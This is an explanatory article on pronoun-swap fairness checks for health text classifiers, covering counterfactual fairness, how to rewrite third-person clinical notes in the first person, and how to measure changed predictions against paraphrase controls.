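# Pronoun-swap fairness checks for health text classifiers and what a changed prediction shows

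## What a pronoun-swap check is

A pronoun-swap check is a test for programs that classify text. The tester takes a text in the third person ("she cannot sleep"), rewrites it in the first person ("I cannot sleep") with any grammatical changes this requires, and runs both versions through the program. If the predicted class differs between the two, the pair counts as a flip. These checks appeal to people who audit software for bias because they require only the program and some texts, not medical records or knowledge of who is really ill.

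The programs at issue are screening classifiers, which indicate whether the writer or subject of a text may have a disorder and should be assessed further. WHO's *Screening programmes* (2020) describes screening in general as looking for people at higher risk within an apparently healthy population, so that treatment can start early. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, lists diary entries, patients' own narratives, interview transcripts, hospital notes and discharge summaries among the inputs that researchers have tried. Diaries mostly use "I", while clinicians' notes mostly use "he", "she" or "the patient", so one tool may well receive both forms.

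A flipped prediction does not by itself prove gender bias, because the swap changes several things at once. No published study seems to have run exactly this third-to-first-person check on a health classifier and then compared the flips with clinical diagnoses. Most of what researchers know comes from similar edits, mainly gender swaps, which replace "she" with "he" or the reverse.

### From text to score to class

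*Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (Arias de la Torre, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies of depression screening from speech and writing. The text-based programs in the review break a transcript into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn the tokens into numbers that reflect their context, and classify the speaker as depressed or not, usually based on a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the program's weights until texts from people labeled "depressed" tend to score high and other texts low. The labels mostly come from the eight- or nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire, on which a total of 10 or more usually counts as possible depression. Nothing in this procedure separates symptoms from grammar, so "she" and "I" can change the score just as "worthless" can.

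A threshold then turns the score into a class. With a threshold of 0.5, the tool flags only texts that score 0.5 or more. The threshold doesn't have to be 0.5, because a score need not be a strict probability and developers often pick the threshold to suit the task. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used data from one group of students to choose thresholds of 0.38, 0.50 and 0.174 for three models on the same task.

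At a given threshold, a tool's sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disorder whom it doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so sensitivity rises or stays the same, while specificity falls or stays the same. *A transparent four-feature speech model for depression screening* sets the threshold at 0.170 to miss as few people as possible. On 47 people held back for testing, this gave a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 57%, which means 43 false alarms for every 100 people without depression. *Speech Depression Screening via Multi-Scale Feature Enhancement and Emotion-Aware Contrastive Learning* reports few false alarms but many missed cases at a threshold of 0.5.

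A flag is a reason to assess someone, not a diagnosis, because most of the people flagged may not have the condition. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Remote Questionnaire and Speech Measures*, a screening model for cognitive impairment identified 87.4% of the impaired participants, but only 22.7% of the people it flagged were impaired.

The first-person version of "She has stopped seeing her friends and says she is worthless" is "I have stopped seeing my friends and say I am worthless". Suppose a depression classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives the original a score of 0.44 and the first-person version 0.57 (both scores are invented). It flags only the first-person version, so the pair is a flip. It would flag both versions at a threshold of 0.4 and neither at 0.6. Whether a pair flips therefore depends on the threshold as well as on how far the score moves, which here is 0.13.

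### Counterfactual fairness and its approximation in text

The reasoning behind such tests goes back to a definition of fairness for individuals. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair towards a person if it would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols, a predictor is counterfactually fair if

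$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every possible prediction $y$ and every value $a'$ that the attribute can take. Here $a$ is the person's actual value of the protected attribute, such as gender, and $x$ stands for the other things an observer can see about the person. $\hat{Y}_{a}$ is the prediction with the attribute left at $a$, and $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction with the attribute set to $a'$ instead. The probabilities allow for background factors that nobody observes. Both sides condition on the same facts, $x$ and $a$, because both sides concern the same real person. In words: given everything on record about this person, each possible prediction would have been just as likely had the attribute been different. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, put it more simply, as a comparison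 of every individual with a different version of themselves.

Working this out requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing which features depend on which others. In the example, $x$ includes the text about the woman. We first infer from her record what her unobserved background is probably like, such as how ill she is and how she tends to express distress. We then set gender to male in the model and recompute everything that depends on gender, including the text that someone would have written about this man. Finally, we compute the prediction.

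Auditors of text classifiers rarely have such a model, so they edit words instead. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give this practice a definition of its own. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score for a text $x$, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the set of edited versions of that text. The classifier passes if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$$

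for every text $x$ and every edited version $x'$ in $\Phi(x)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest difference that the auditor will tolerate. Their main case is a program that detects toxic comments. It rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. (When the edits only exchange identity words such as these, the authors speak of counterfactual token fairness.) Health audits have taken up the method. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models in emergency triage, cites Kusner and colleagues, swaps the patient's gender and first name, and keeps the complaint, vital signs, history, medications and allergies as they were.

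Editing a word still differs from changing a person's attribute in the last step of the causal calculation. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what does not depend on the attribute, while a word edit holds constant every word it does not replace. In their car insurance example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, and members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge that group. If an auditor changes the race on the form and leaves the car red, the price stays the same and the insurer passes the check. The insurer fails under the causal definition because a person of another race would have been less likely to own a red car.

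Clinical text can reveal a patient's gender even without "he" or "she". In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) compared clinical notes about male and female patients and found that words for relatives, such as "husband" and "daughter", separated the two groups, as did pronouns and anatomical terms. They then deleted 20 common gender words from a set of notes and trained a program to predict the patient's gender from what remained. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the program scored 0.94 before the deletion. After the deletion, it scored −0.06, about chance, with one pass through the training data, but 0.88 with ten passes. The program was trained to predict gender, and a depression classifier is not, so the result shows only that the notes still contained information about gender, not that a depression classifier would use it.

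The correct answer is sometimes different for the two versions. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. For example, a toxicity classifier should treat "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently because only the first is a common insult. Such pairs are easy to find in medicine. *EQUITRIAGE* leaves out pregnancy and complaints of the testicles, ovaries, prostate and cervix because a gender swap would make these cases implausible.

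Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that social categories such as race and gender often cannot be manipulated counterfactually. To ask what would have happened had this woman been a man, they say, one must first settle what gender is and which other facts about her survive the change, and neither question has an agreed answer. Garg and colleagues can answer that their edits are well defined because they act on content, "rather than the actual identities of individuals". This seems right, but it means the test shows only how a classifier treats two texts, and a claim about how it treats two people needs further argument.

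### Why an auditor might choose the first person

English "I" does not mark gender. Siewierska, in *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, surveyed 378 languages and placed English among the 61 that mark gender on these pronouns only in the third person singular. Changing "she" to "I" therefore removes the pronoun's gender cue, whereas a gender swap replaces it with the opposite cue. This works in English and similar languages, but not in Ngala, a language of Papua New Guinea, where men and women use different words for "I" and the same change would keep the cue.

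An auditor can also remove "she" without switching to the first person. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark of medical triage by language models, uses a model to rewrite "he" as "they" and "66-year-old male" as "66-year-old patient". The text is still in the third person and about someone other than the writer, so "they" is the cleaner edit for an auditor who cares only about gender.

What the first-person version adds is a test of grammatical person itself. A tool whose developers trained it on diaries may behave oddly on a nurse's notes, and a comparison of "she" with "I" can bring this out where "they" cannot. Auditors may also have little else to go on. Of the ten studies that Arias de la Torre and colleagues reviewed, only one reported performance separately for men and women. (It found no meaningful difference.)

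### Demographic bias and grammatical bias

A classifier shows demographic bias when its predictions or errors differ between groups of people in a way that their health does not justify, which wrongs a group. It shows grammatical bias when the form of a sentence, such as its grammatical person, changes the prediction although it should not. Grammatical bias is a fault in how the program handles language, and it can affect men and women equally.

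Comparing only the "she" and "I" versions cannot separate these, since the gender cue and the grammatical person change together. A third version, "He has stopped seeing his friends and says he is worthless", changes only the gender. If it also scores 0.44, the same as the original, then the choice between "he" and "she" makes no difference to the score of this sentence, and the rise to 0.57 must come from something else that changed in the first-person version. If the "he" version scores 0.57 instead, only the "she" version has the lower score, and demographic bias becomes a serious possible explanation. One sentence is not enough to settle the question either way, but "he" and "she" are the right versions to compare when checking for gender bias.

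The two faults can also overlap. Young children and people with dementia often come to a clinician's attention through a parent's or carer's report. If a classifier gives third-person texts lower scores across the board, it will miss more of the ill people in those groups, even though words for age or disability don't affect the scores.

A flip in the example about the woman and her friends could therefore mean any of the following, and more than one may be true at once:

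- Demographic bias: the words "she" and "her" lowered the score because of the gender they signal, and the score rose when they went.
- Grammatical bias: the classifier scores first-person sentences higher than third-person ones whatever their content, perhaps because of the texts in its training data.
- A real change of meaning: the rewrite turns a report about someone else into a statement by the experiencer, the person who has the symptoms, and the two may deserve different answers.
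- Use of a clinical marker: people with depression use first-person words slightly more often than others do, and the classifier has picked up this weak but genuine association.
- General instability: some harmless rewordings flip the answer too, and this flip may be no more than that; Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that a language model changed 14.9% of its answers to medical exam questions after gender swaps and 14.1% after mere paraphrases.

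## How a third-person text is rewritten in the first person

A bad rewrite can also flip the prediction. "She cannot sleep" is easy to convert to the first person, but a clinical note that mentions several people takes five steps.

1. Find every expression that might refer to the person of interest, including names and descriptions such as "the patient".
2. Decide which of them really do.
3. Replace each of those with the first-person form for its grammatical role.
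4. Repair the verbs, so that "she sleeps" becomes "I sleep" and "she is" becomes "I am".
5. Compare the result with the original.

Step 3 looks like a simple lookup:

| Role in the sentence | "She" | "He" | Singular "they" | First person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | she | he | they | I |
| Object | her | him | them | me |
| Possessive before a noun | her | his | their | my |
| Possessive on its own | hers | his | theirs | mine |
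| Reflexive | herself | himself | themself, themselves | myself |

Some third-person pronouns have two possible first-person replacements. "Her" can become "me" or "my", and "his" can become "my" or "mine", while "him" always becomes "me". A word list that always turns "her" into "my" will therefore break some sentences about women ("it worries her" becomes "it worries my") but get the same sentences about men right ("it worries him" becomes "it worries me"). Always turning "his" into "my" fails only in phrases like "the choice was his", which are much rarer. If the classifier reacts to broken grammar, the auditor will find a difference between women and men that the word list caused.

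### A note with two women in it

Take this invented note about a patient called Anna and her sister:

> Anna Reed is pregnant, and her husband left her in March. Her sister says she has been cooking for her and adds, "She blames herself." The patient says the problem is hers to solve. They do not want medication.

A naive word list turns every "she" into "I", "her" into "my", "hers" into "mine" and "herself" into "myself":

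> Anna Reed is pregnant, and my husband left my in March. My sister says I has been cooking for my and adds, "I blames myself." The patient says the problem is mine to solve. They do not want medication.

The broken grammar is easy to spot, and a few more rules would fix "left my" and "I has". The mistakes about who is who are worse, because those rules would not correct them. In the second sentence "she" is the sister and "her" is Anna, but both have become "I", a single person who cooks for herself. A patient who needs help with meals now seems to be coping. Inside the quotation marks, "I" means whoever is speaking, so the self-blame has moved from Anna to her sister. "Anna Reed" and "the patient" were not replaced, so they look like other people, one of whom is pregnant. "They", which here means Anna, was not replaced either.

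A correct version reads:

> I am pregnant, and my husband left me in March. My sister says she has been cooking for me and adds that I blame myself. I say the problem is mine to solve. I do not want medication.

Rewriting a third-person text in the first person requires coreference resolution, which means working out which expressions refer to the same person. Grammar alone doesn't always settle this. If a text about Anna and her sister says "she cooks for her", either woman could be the cook, and a later "they" could mean both women, in which case it should become "we". Lee, Zu and colleagues (2020), in *Converting the Point of View of Messages Spoken to Virtual Assistants*, assumed that an ambiguous "he" or "she" in a message always meant the person receiving it. For an audit, it is better to replace the ambiguous pronoun with a name in every version of the text, as Fernandes, Santos and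 Vaz-de-Melo (2026) did in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*. If nobody can tell who is meant, the auditor should leave the text out.

The rewriter also has to decide how to handle quotations. The correct version above turns the sister's words into reported speech. Keeping the quotation would also have been accurate, but Anna would then be "I" in most of the note and "she" in one place.

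In some notes, "I" already refers to the clinician, so "I advised her to rest" would become "I advised me to rest". The auditor can avoid this by first changing the clinician's "I" to "the doctor", again in both versions.

### Gender cues that stay behind

The pronouns for Anna no longer show her gender, but "pregnant" does, and "my husband" strongly suggests it. Her name disappeared only because "I" replaced it. If the sister had said "Anna, you need help", the name would still be in the text.

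A first-person text can still contain cues like these, and language models can respond to them. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, took 11,270 online posts whose writers describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, make the writer a man or a woman by changing only gendered wording, such as pronouns, nouns and kinship terms. Four language models then judged the posts, and the odds that they blamed the writer were 9% to 52% lower for women than for men. The study measured blame rather than depression, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about how a health classifier would behave.

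Some cues are gendered only in context, and no word list will catch them all. In *Matriarchy Classics*, Draelos (2026) swapped the gender of every character in *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Great Gatsby*. One man in *Gatsby* has shaving lather on his cheekbone. Draelos made this character a woman and changed "cheekbone" to "ankle" by hand, although "cheekbone" isn't normally a gendered word. Pregnancy had no male equivalent, so the new *Gatsby* contains the line "The next April David had his little boy".

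An auditor who wants fewer gender cues can write "my spouse" for "my husband", as long as the third-person version also uses "her spouse". "Pregnant" has to stay, because removing it would remove a medical fact. Even a thorough clean-up probably won't remove every cue, since Minot and colleagues could still recover patients' gender after deleting the most common gender words. If the audit only tests grammatical person, leaving the cues in both versions is simpler and does no harm.

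### Word lists, trained models and language models

Draelos's rule-based program is predictable because it can change only pronouns, characters' names and the words in its list of more than 930 entries. The program uses a language model only to choose between "him" and "his" or between "her" and "hers". Rules then insert the model's choice and check that it was one of the permitted words. About 15 of the 7,104 sentences in *Pride and Prejudice* (0.2%) and about 42 of the 3,407 in *Gatsby* (1.2%) needed correction. The *Gatsby* figure is the better guide because Draelos read all of that novel but only long excerpts of *Pride and Prejudice*. One of the errors turned "Daisy put her arm through his" into "David put his arm through her".

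Even 1.2% is probably too optimistic for a pronoun swap, because rewriting a text in the first person requires working out whom each "she" refers to and changing the verbs to match. Neither step is needed when every woman becomes a man and every man a woman.

Rules also take little effort to run on a large scale, which makes it tempting to skip checking the results. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, used a rule to put "you" into the third person in 24,116 online comments, so that "I recommend you also read this awesome article" became "I recommend they also read this awesome article". They acknowledge that no human judged the edited comments. For a smaller set, they had a language model write two paraphrases of each comment, one that kept "you" and one that didn't. This is a sensible safeguard because comparing the paraphrases avoids the rule's sometimes clumsy wording.

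An older approach changes a sentence's grammatical structure instead of editing its words. The storytelling program in *Narrative Variations in a Virtual Storyteller* (2017) stores each sentence as a grammatical structure. To make the crow in "The crow flew herself to the window" the narrator, the program marks the crow as first person, and its sentence generator produces "I" and "myself". The program has these structures because it composes the story itself. A nurse's note is plain text, so a parser would have to work out the structure and would introduce its own errors.

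Between about 2020 and 2022, researchers trained models to rewrite text. Lee and colleagues compared such models with hand-written rules on voice messages, where "tell Bob I'm running late" should become something like "Joe says he's running late". They measured how closely the wording matched a human's version using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100. The rules scored 46.6 and the best trained model 63.8, although some of that gap may be style rather than error. In a small human check, two of the trained models preserved the message in 94% and 98% of cases. Trained models tend to add or drop rare words that carry the content, Lee and colleagues noted, and in a clinical note those words would be drug names.

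*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) reports a similar advantage for edits of gender, race and age. Its model, trained on 98,583 rewrites by people, scored 86.7 on BLEU, against 80.6 and 72.3 for two rule-based tools. In one printed example, however, the model also changed a lower-case "i" and "march" to "I" and "March". A depression classifier for social media posts might well use such typing habits, so a silent correction adds another difference between the two versions.

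Prompting a general language model is now the easiest method. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) provides the best early comparison of methods, using the task of removing references to Islam from online comments. Human raters accepted 84.5% of the edits made with a word-substitution list, 62.3% of those made by a language model and 33.0% of those made by deleting the words. The language model's edits were mostly fluent (95.7%), but more than a quarter left some reference to Islam in place. On three other topics, the list and the model did about equally well. Models have improved greatly since then, so these percentages are out of date, but fluent text that misses part of the instruction is still a problem. When Draelos asked ChatGPT in July 2026 to swap only the gendered words in the opening of *Gatsby*, it changed the narrator's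 dog from male to female but left his Finnish housekeeper a woman.

More recent studies that checked their rewrites report better results. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4o, and human judges rated 97.2% of a sample of the rewrites as internally consistent. In a separate audit of 50 rewrites, 92% conveyed the writer's intended gender. However, Fernandes and colleagues found enough mistakes in a language model's conversions that they reviewed 3,850 sentences by hand.

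In medical text, the bigger danger is that the model invents details. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had open models of up to 24 billion parameters turn patients' first-person accounts into third-person clinical summaries, with instructions to add nothing. Even so, 34% of the summaries gave an age in years that the account didn't contain. Between 19% and 29%, depending on the style of the account, included a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that wasn't in it. The best model invented details in 5% of its summaries and the worst in 39%.

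A language model wrote the accounts by retelling exam cases in patients' voices. Three physicians reviewed 300 retellings, a third of them in a clinical voice, and found no fact missing or altered. But when language models listed what was new, they found at least one clinically relevant addition in 79% to 94% of the first-person retellings. These were free retellings, more than twice as long as the clinical ones, so a plain pronoun swap should add far less. Still, an auditor who checks only for missing or altered facts will miss anything the model has added.

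In *MIMIC-SR-ICD11*, Wu, Wang and Rus (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to turn real hospital discharge notes from third-person text into first-person reports. They prompted it to leave out examination findings, test results and professional assessments, so the two versions differ in medical content as well as in person. Medical students refined the prompt on ten notes, and the paper gives no error rate for the conversion. The reports may be suitable for training diagnostic models, as intended, but the notes and reports wouldn't work as pairs for a fairness check.

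Draelos's way of dividing the work seems the best available for a pronoun swap. A person or a language model decides which expressions refer to the patient, and rules replace them, so nothing else in the text can change.

### Why the reverse edit has to choose a gender

An auditor can rewrite a third-person text in the first person without knowing anyone's gender, because "she", "he" and singular "they" all become "I". To rewrite a first-person text in the third person, the auditor has to choose one of those three pronouns, and there may be nothing in the text to show which is right.

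A model may make up missing information. In *He Said, She Said*, Bertsch, Neubig and Gormley (2022) trained a model to turn chat messages into third-person statements. In one message, Hannah asks an unnamed "you" for Betty's number. Given only that message, the model wrote "Hannah asks John if he has Betty's number", although the other person was called Amanda. In 86% of 22 conversations, two annotators preferred the results when the model was given the whole conversation. A diary may offer no further context, since people rarely state their own gender when writing to themselves.

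An auditor who changes a diary's "I" to "she" adds a gender cue that wasn't there, and needs a "he" version as well to check whether the cue affects the prediction. Neutral wording avoids choosing a gender but has other problems. Lee and colleagues used "they" when they didn't know the gender, but readers can mistake "they" for a plural. The rewriting prompt in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) changes the writer of a post to "Person A", and the one in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses "the main person". Hardly anyone writes about a friend or a patient like that. "The patient" sounds more natural in a medical text, but it also implies that the person is already in care, which a health classifier could easily use as evidence of illness.

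### What the finished edit has changed

Even a faultless rewrite of Anna's note differs from the original in five ways:

- **Gender cue.** "Anna" and the female pronouns for her are gone. "Pregnant" and "my husband" remain, and so does one "she", which refers to the sister.
- **Experiencer.** Anna, who has the symptoms, is now also the writer.
- **First-person words.** The original has none in 39 words. The new version has 10 in 38.
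- **Genre.** A clinician's note has become a patient's statement, or half of one. Nobody would naturally write "I say the problem is mine to solve", and the stock phrase "she denies suicidal thoughts" becomes the equally odd "I deny suicidal thoughts". The classifier may never have met such sentences in training.
- **Tokens.** "Blames" has become "blame", the quotation marks have gone and "that" is new. In a classifier that represents words in context, the numbers for the unchanged words shift as well.

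### When to accept a pair

Fryer and colleagues asked their raters whether an edited text was fluent, whether the sensitive attribute was gone, whether the text deserved the same label as the original and how similar its meaning was. At least two people rated each text. Adapted to the pronoun swap, and with a check for invented facts, the questions become:

1. Does every "I", "me", "my", "mine" and "myself" outside quotations refer to the person of interest?
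2. Has the auditor replaced every name, description and pronoun that referred to that person, or kept it on purpose?
3. Does each symptom and action still belong to the same person as before?
4. Do both versions contain the same facts, including doses, dates and words like "not", with nothing missing and nothing new?
5. Is the grammar correct, and could a real person have written the text?
6. Are the remaining gender cues, apart from the pronouns, the same in both versions?
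7. Would a clinician want the same answer for both?

If the answer to any of the first six questions is "no", the pair needs to be repaired or dropped. A "no" to the last question makes the pair an asymmetric counterfactual, which is unsuitable for a test that expects the same prediction for both texts.

The raters should decide which pairs to reject before anyone runs the classifier. Otherwise they may look harder for faults in the pairs whose predictions changed than in the others. It also helps to count rejections separately for texts about women and texts about men, since a difference between the counts will be the first sign that the rewriting method handles "him" better than "her".

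## How changed predictions are counted and compared with ordinary instability

Once the raters have accepted a set of pairs, the auditor can run the classifier on both versions of each text and count the predictions that change. The count means little by itself, because some predictions also change when someone merely rewords a text. The auditor also needs to know the direction of the changes and how many a harmless edit of similar size would have caused.

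### Counting flips

Take $N$ pairs. Let $n_{01}$ be the number of texts that the classifier flags only in the edited version, and $n_{10}$ the number that it flags only in the original. The flip rate is

$$\text{FR} = \frac{n_{01} + n_{10}}{N}$$

and the directional flip rates are $n_{01}/N$ and $n_{10}/N$. Their difference, $(n_{01} - n_{10})/N$, is the net shift, or the change in the share of texts that the tool flags. If 5% of the texts flip each way, the flip rate is 10% and the tool flags as many texts as before. If 10% flip upwards and none flip back, the flip rate is still 10%, but the tool flags 100 more texts in every 1,000.

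In real models, changed predictions sometimes lean against one gender and sometimes show no clear lean. In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) asked six language models whether 8,243 political statements were true, and changed only the speaker's job title, for example from "Assemblyman" to "Assemblywoman". Depending on the model, this changed between 6.5% and 23.6% of the verdicts. GPT-4.1 Mini changed about 6.5% of its verdicts, with no significant lean against either gender. Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B called statements false more often when the speaker was a man, although the effect was small.

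Directional rates can also use a different denominator. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) defines the positive switch rate as the number of upward flips divided by the number of originals that the classifier did not flag, and the negative switch rate as the number of downward flips divided by the number of originals that it did flag. The choice of denominator matters for rare conditions. If a tool flags 20 texts out of 1,000 and an edit removes 10 of those flags and adds none, the flip rate is only 1%, but the negative switch rate is 50%. The label distance in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) has a similar purpose. It divides the number of flips by the number of texts that the classifier flags in at least one version, which also gives 50% here.

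Studies define a flip differently, which can greatly change the flip rate they report. *PSF-Med* (2026), a benchmark for medical models that answer questions about images, counts a question as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the answer. If each paraphrase had a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others, a question with five paraphrases would have a 23% chance of counting as flipped. The models in *Unequal Verdicts* show the same effect. Llama-3.2 3B's answers differed on at most 23.6% of statements when Chalehchaleh and colleagues compared two versions of the job title, but on 35.1% when they counted any difference among the male, female and neutral versions. An auditor who compares one swap with five paraphrases should therefore average the flip rate over the paraphrases instead of counting a text as flipped if any paraphrase changes its prediction.

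### Measuring how far the score moves

A flip count includes only score changes that cross the classification threshold, whatever their size. With a threshold of 0.5, it includes a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 but not a much larger fall from 0.95 to 0.60.

Garg and colleagues avoid this with the counterfactual token fairness gap, which averages the differences between scores. For one text $x$ with a set of edited versions $\Phi(x)$, it is

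$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|} \sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

where $f$ is the classifier's score and $|\Phi(x)|$ is the number of edited versions. The gap for a whole dataset is the average over all texts that have at least one edited version. In a pronoun-swap check each text has only one, so the gap is simply the average distance between the "she" or "he" score and the "I" score. The toxicity classifier that Garg and colleagues tested had a gap of 0.140 on short harmless comments and 0.241 on toxic ones. They kept these apart because a toxic comment is more likely to deserve a different score once the identity word changes, and they then used the gap to compare ways of retraining the classifier.

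Because the gap uses absolute values, it can be the same whether scores rise consistently or some rise and others fall. The signed average, which is the mean of $f(x') - f(x)$ over all texts, separates these cases. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis* calls it "score sensitivity". If the gap is 0.10 and the signed average is near zero, the classifier is unstable but has no overall tendency to raise or lower scores. If both are 0.10, every score has risen or stayed the same.

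Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the two sets of class probabilities instead of two single scores. Let $P$ be the probabilities for the original text, $Q$ those for the edited text, and $M$ the average of the two. Then

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad \text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_k P(k) \log_2 \frac{P(k)}{M(k)}$$

where $k$ runs over the classes, here "flag" and "don't flag". KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which auditors sometimes use directly as $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$. That has no upper limit, and its value depends on which text comes first. Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and always lies between 0, for identical probabilities, and 1.

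The measures rank the same changes very differently:

| Score before | Score after | Flip at 0.5? | Score gap | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.57 | Yes | 0.13 | 0.012 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | No | 0.35 | 0.141 |

The top row is the invented example of the woman who has stopped seeing her friends. By Jensen-Shannon divergence, the fall from 0.95 to 0.60 is more than ten times as large as the change in that example, but it does not count as a flip. The divergence also gives more weight to changes near 0 and 1. A rise of 0.10 scores 0.037 when it is from 0.89 to 0.99, but only 0.007 when it is from 0.50 to 0.60.

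None of this helps if the tool reports only a class. The developers of some large language models don't release the probabilities behind an answer, so auditors of these models have to rely on flips.

### Why flips cluster near the threshold

A text's prediction can flip only if its score moves far enough to reach the threshold. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) prove in *Same Text, Different Prediction* that, for any number of classes, the predicted class cannot change if its lead over the runner-up is more than twice the total variation distance. That distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.70 has to fall by at least 0.20 for the prediction to flip.

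The flip rate depends on how many texts lie near the threshold. Suppose an edit raises every score by 0.05. If 150 of 1,000 texts score from 0.45 up to 0.50, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 has a flip rate of 15%. If only 20 texts score from 0.12 up to 0.17, the same classifier with a threshold of 0.17 has a flip rate of 2%, even though it is equally sensitive to the edit. For the same reason, an auditor who collects borderline cases will find many more flips than one who tests only clear-cut cases.

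Experiments on models that answer questions about images support this. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, added unrelated text to yes-or-no questions and found that flips were most common where the model had favoured one answer only slightly. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), a medical model's uncertainty predicted which of its answers would change after paraphrasing. In about 82% of pairs made up of one answer that flipped and one that didn't, the model was more uncertain about the one that flipped.

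Wang and colleagues found that irrelevant changes can shift a model's answers mostly in one direction. On one benchmark, unrelated text changed 20.5% of the model Qwen2-VL-2B's answers and lowered the share of "yes" answers by 16.8 percentage points, so about nine in ten of the changed answers must have gone from "yes" to "no". An auditor who finds a net shift after a pronoun swap should therefore also check whether paraphrasing produces one.

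A prediction can change even when the text stays the same. Kasa and colleagues trained 180 text classifiers and ran them under different technical settings. At full numerical precision, changing the number of texts processed together altered none of 226,104 predicted classes. At a lower, faster precision, the same change moved one prediction by 56.7 percentage points. Padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long, also affected the output of some classifiers. Under identical settings, the classifiers gave exactly the same scores each time. Since a pronoun swap often changes a text's length, the auditor should give both versions the same padding and keep every other setting fixed.

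### Comparing the swap with a paraphrase

Language models that sample their answers can answer the same question differently each time, so one possible control is to repeat the question. Yang and colleagues use causal inference to argue that this isn't enough. To test the effect of a patient's gender, an auditor has to express the gender in words, such as "he", "male" or a man's name. Each choice also changes the vocabulary, grammar and tokens, and any of these may affect the model's output. The edit is a compound treatment, which combines gender with the words that convey it. The effect of gender has a single value only if every wording would have the same effect. Researchers in causal inference call this assumption treatment variation irrelevance, and it often fails for language models because their output depends on wording. In a pronoun swap, even a perfectly chosen wording would not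 separate the gender cue from the grammatical person.

Yang and colleagues add a control edit that should make no difference, like a placebo in a drug trial, rather than trying to find an edit that changes only one thing. They then ask whether the edit of interest changes the output more than the control does. Their main control is a paraphrase, and its effect depends on how much it rewords. When they paraphrased medical cases and changed 5% of the tokens, a small language model changed 6% of its answers on whether the patient could manage at home. When they changed 60% of the tokens, the model changed 14% of its answers. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a thorough paraphrase would therefore make the swap look harmless. A long rewrite would look important if the control were a one-word paraphrase.

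The paraphrase therefore has to match the size of the edit. For each text, Yang and colleagues measured the percentage of tokens the edit changed and had a language model write a paraphrase that changed about the same percentage. The model had up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of this target. If it failed, they used the closest attempt that changed less than the target. In one case, the gender swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase changed "a somewhat intense ache" to "a fairly intense ache".

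This worked well for gender edits, most of which changed no more than 5% of the tokens. For edits that changed more than 20%, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came close enough. A pronoun swap is likely to change more than 20%. Turning the invented note about Anna Reed into the first person takes 16 word changes, counting additions and deletions, in a text of 39 words, or about 41%. Rewording that much of a short note without changing the facts is hard. A practical alternative is to paraphrase each text at several levels, say 10%, 20% and 40%, and see how the flip rate grows. The paraphrases should keep "she" or "he" throughout, or they will introduce part of the edit they are meant to control for.

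Even a well-matched paraphrase is an imperfect control for a pronoun swap. Paraphrases mostly replace content words and rearrange phrases, while a pronoun swap replaces short, very common words and verb endings. A classifier could be more sensitive to one kind of change for reasons unrelated to bias.

### Gender swaps in medical exam questions

Yang and colleagues applied the method to 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. They excluded questions in which gender was clinically relevant, so a gender swap should not have changed the diagnosis. The flip rates already mentioned, 14.9% for the swap and 14.1% for the paraphrase, come from a model with 8 billion parameters, and chance could easily produce a difference that small (p = 0.27). Anyone who saw only the 14.9% would probably have concluded that the model was strongly biased.

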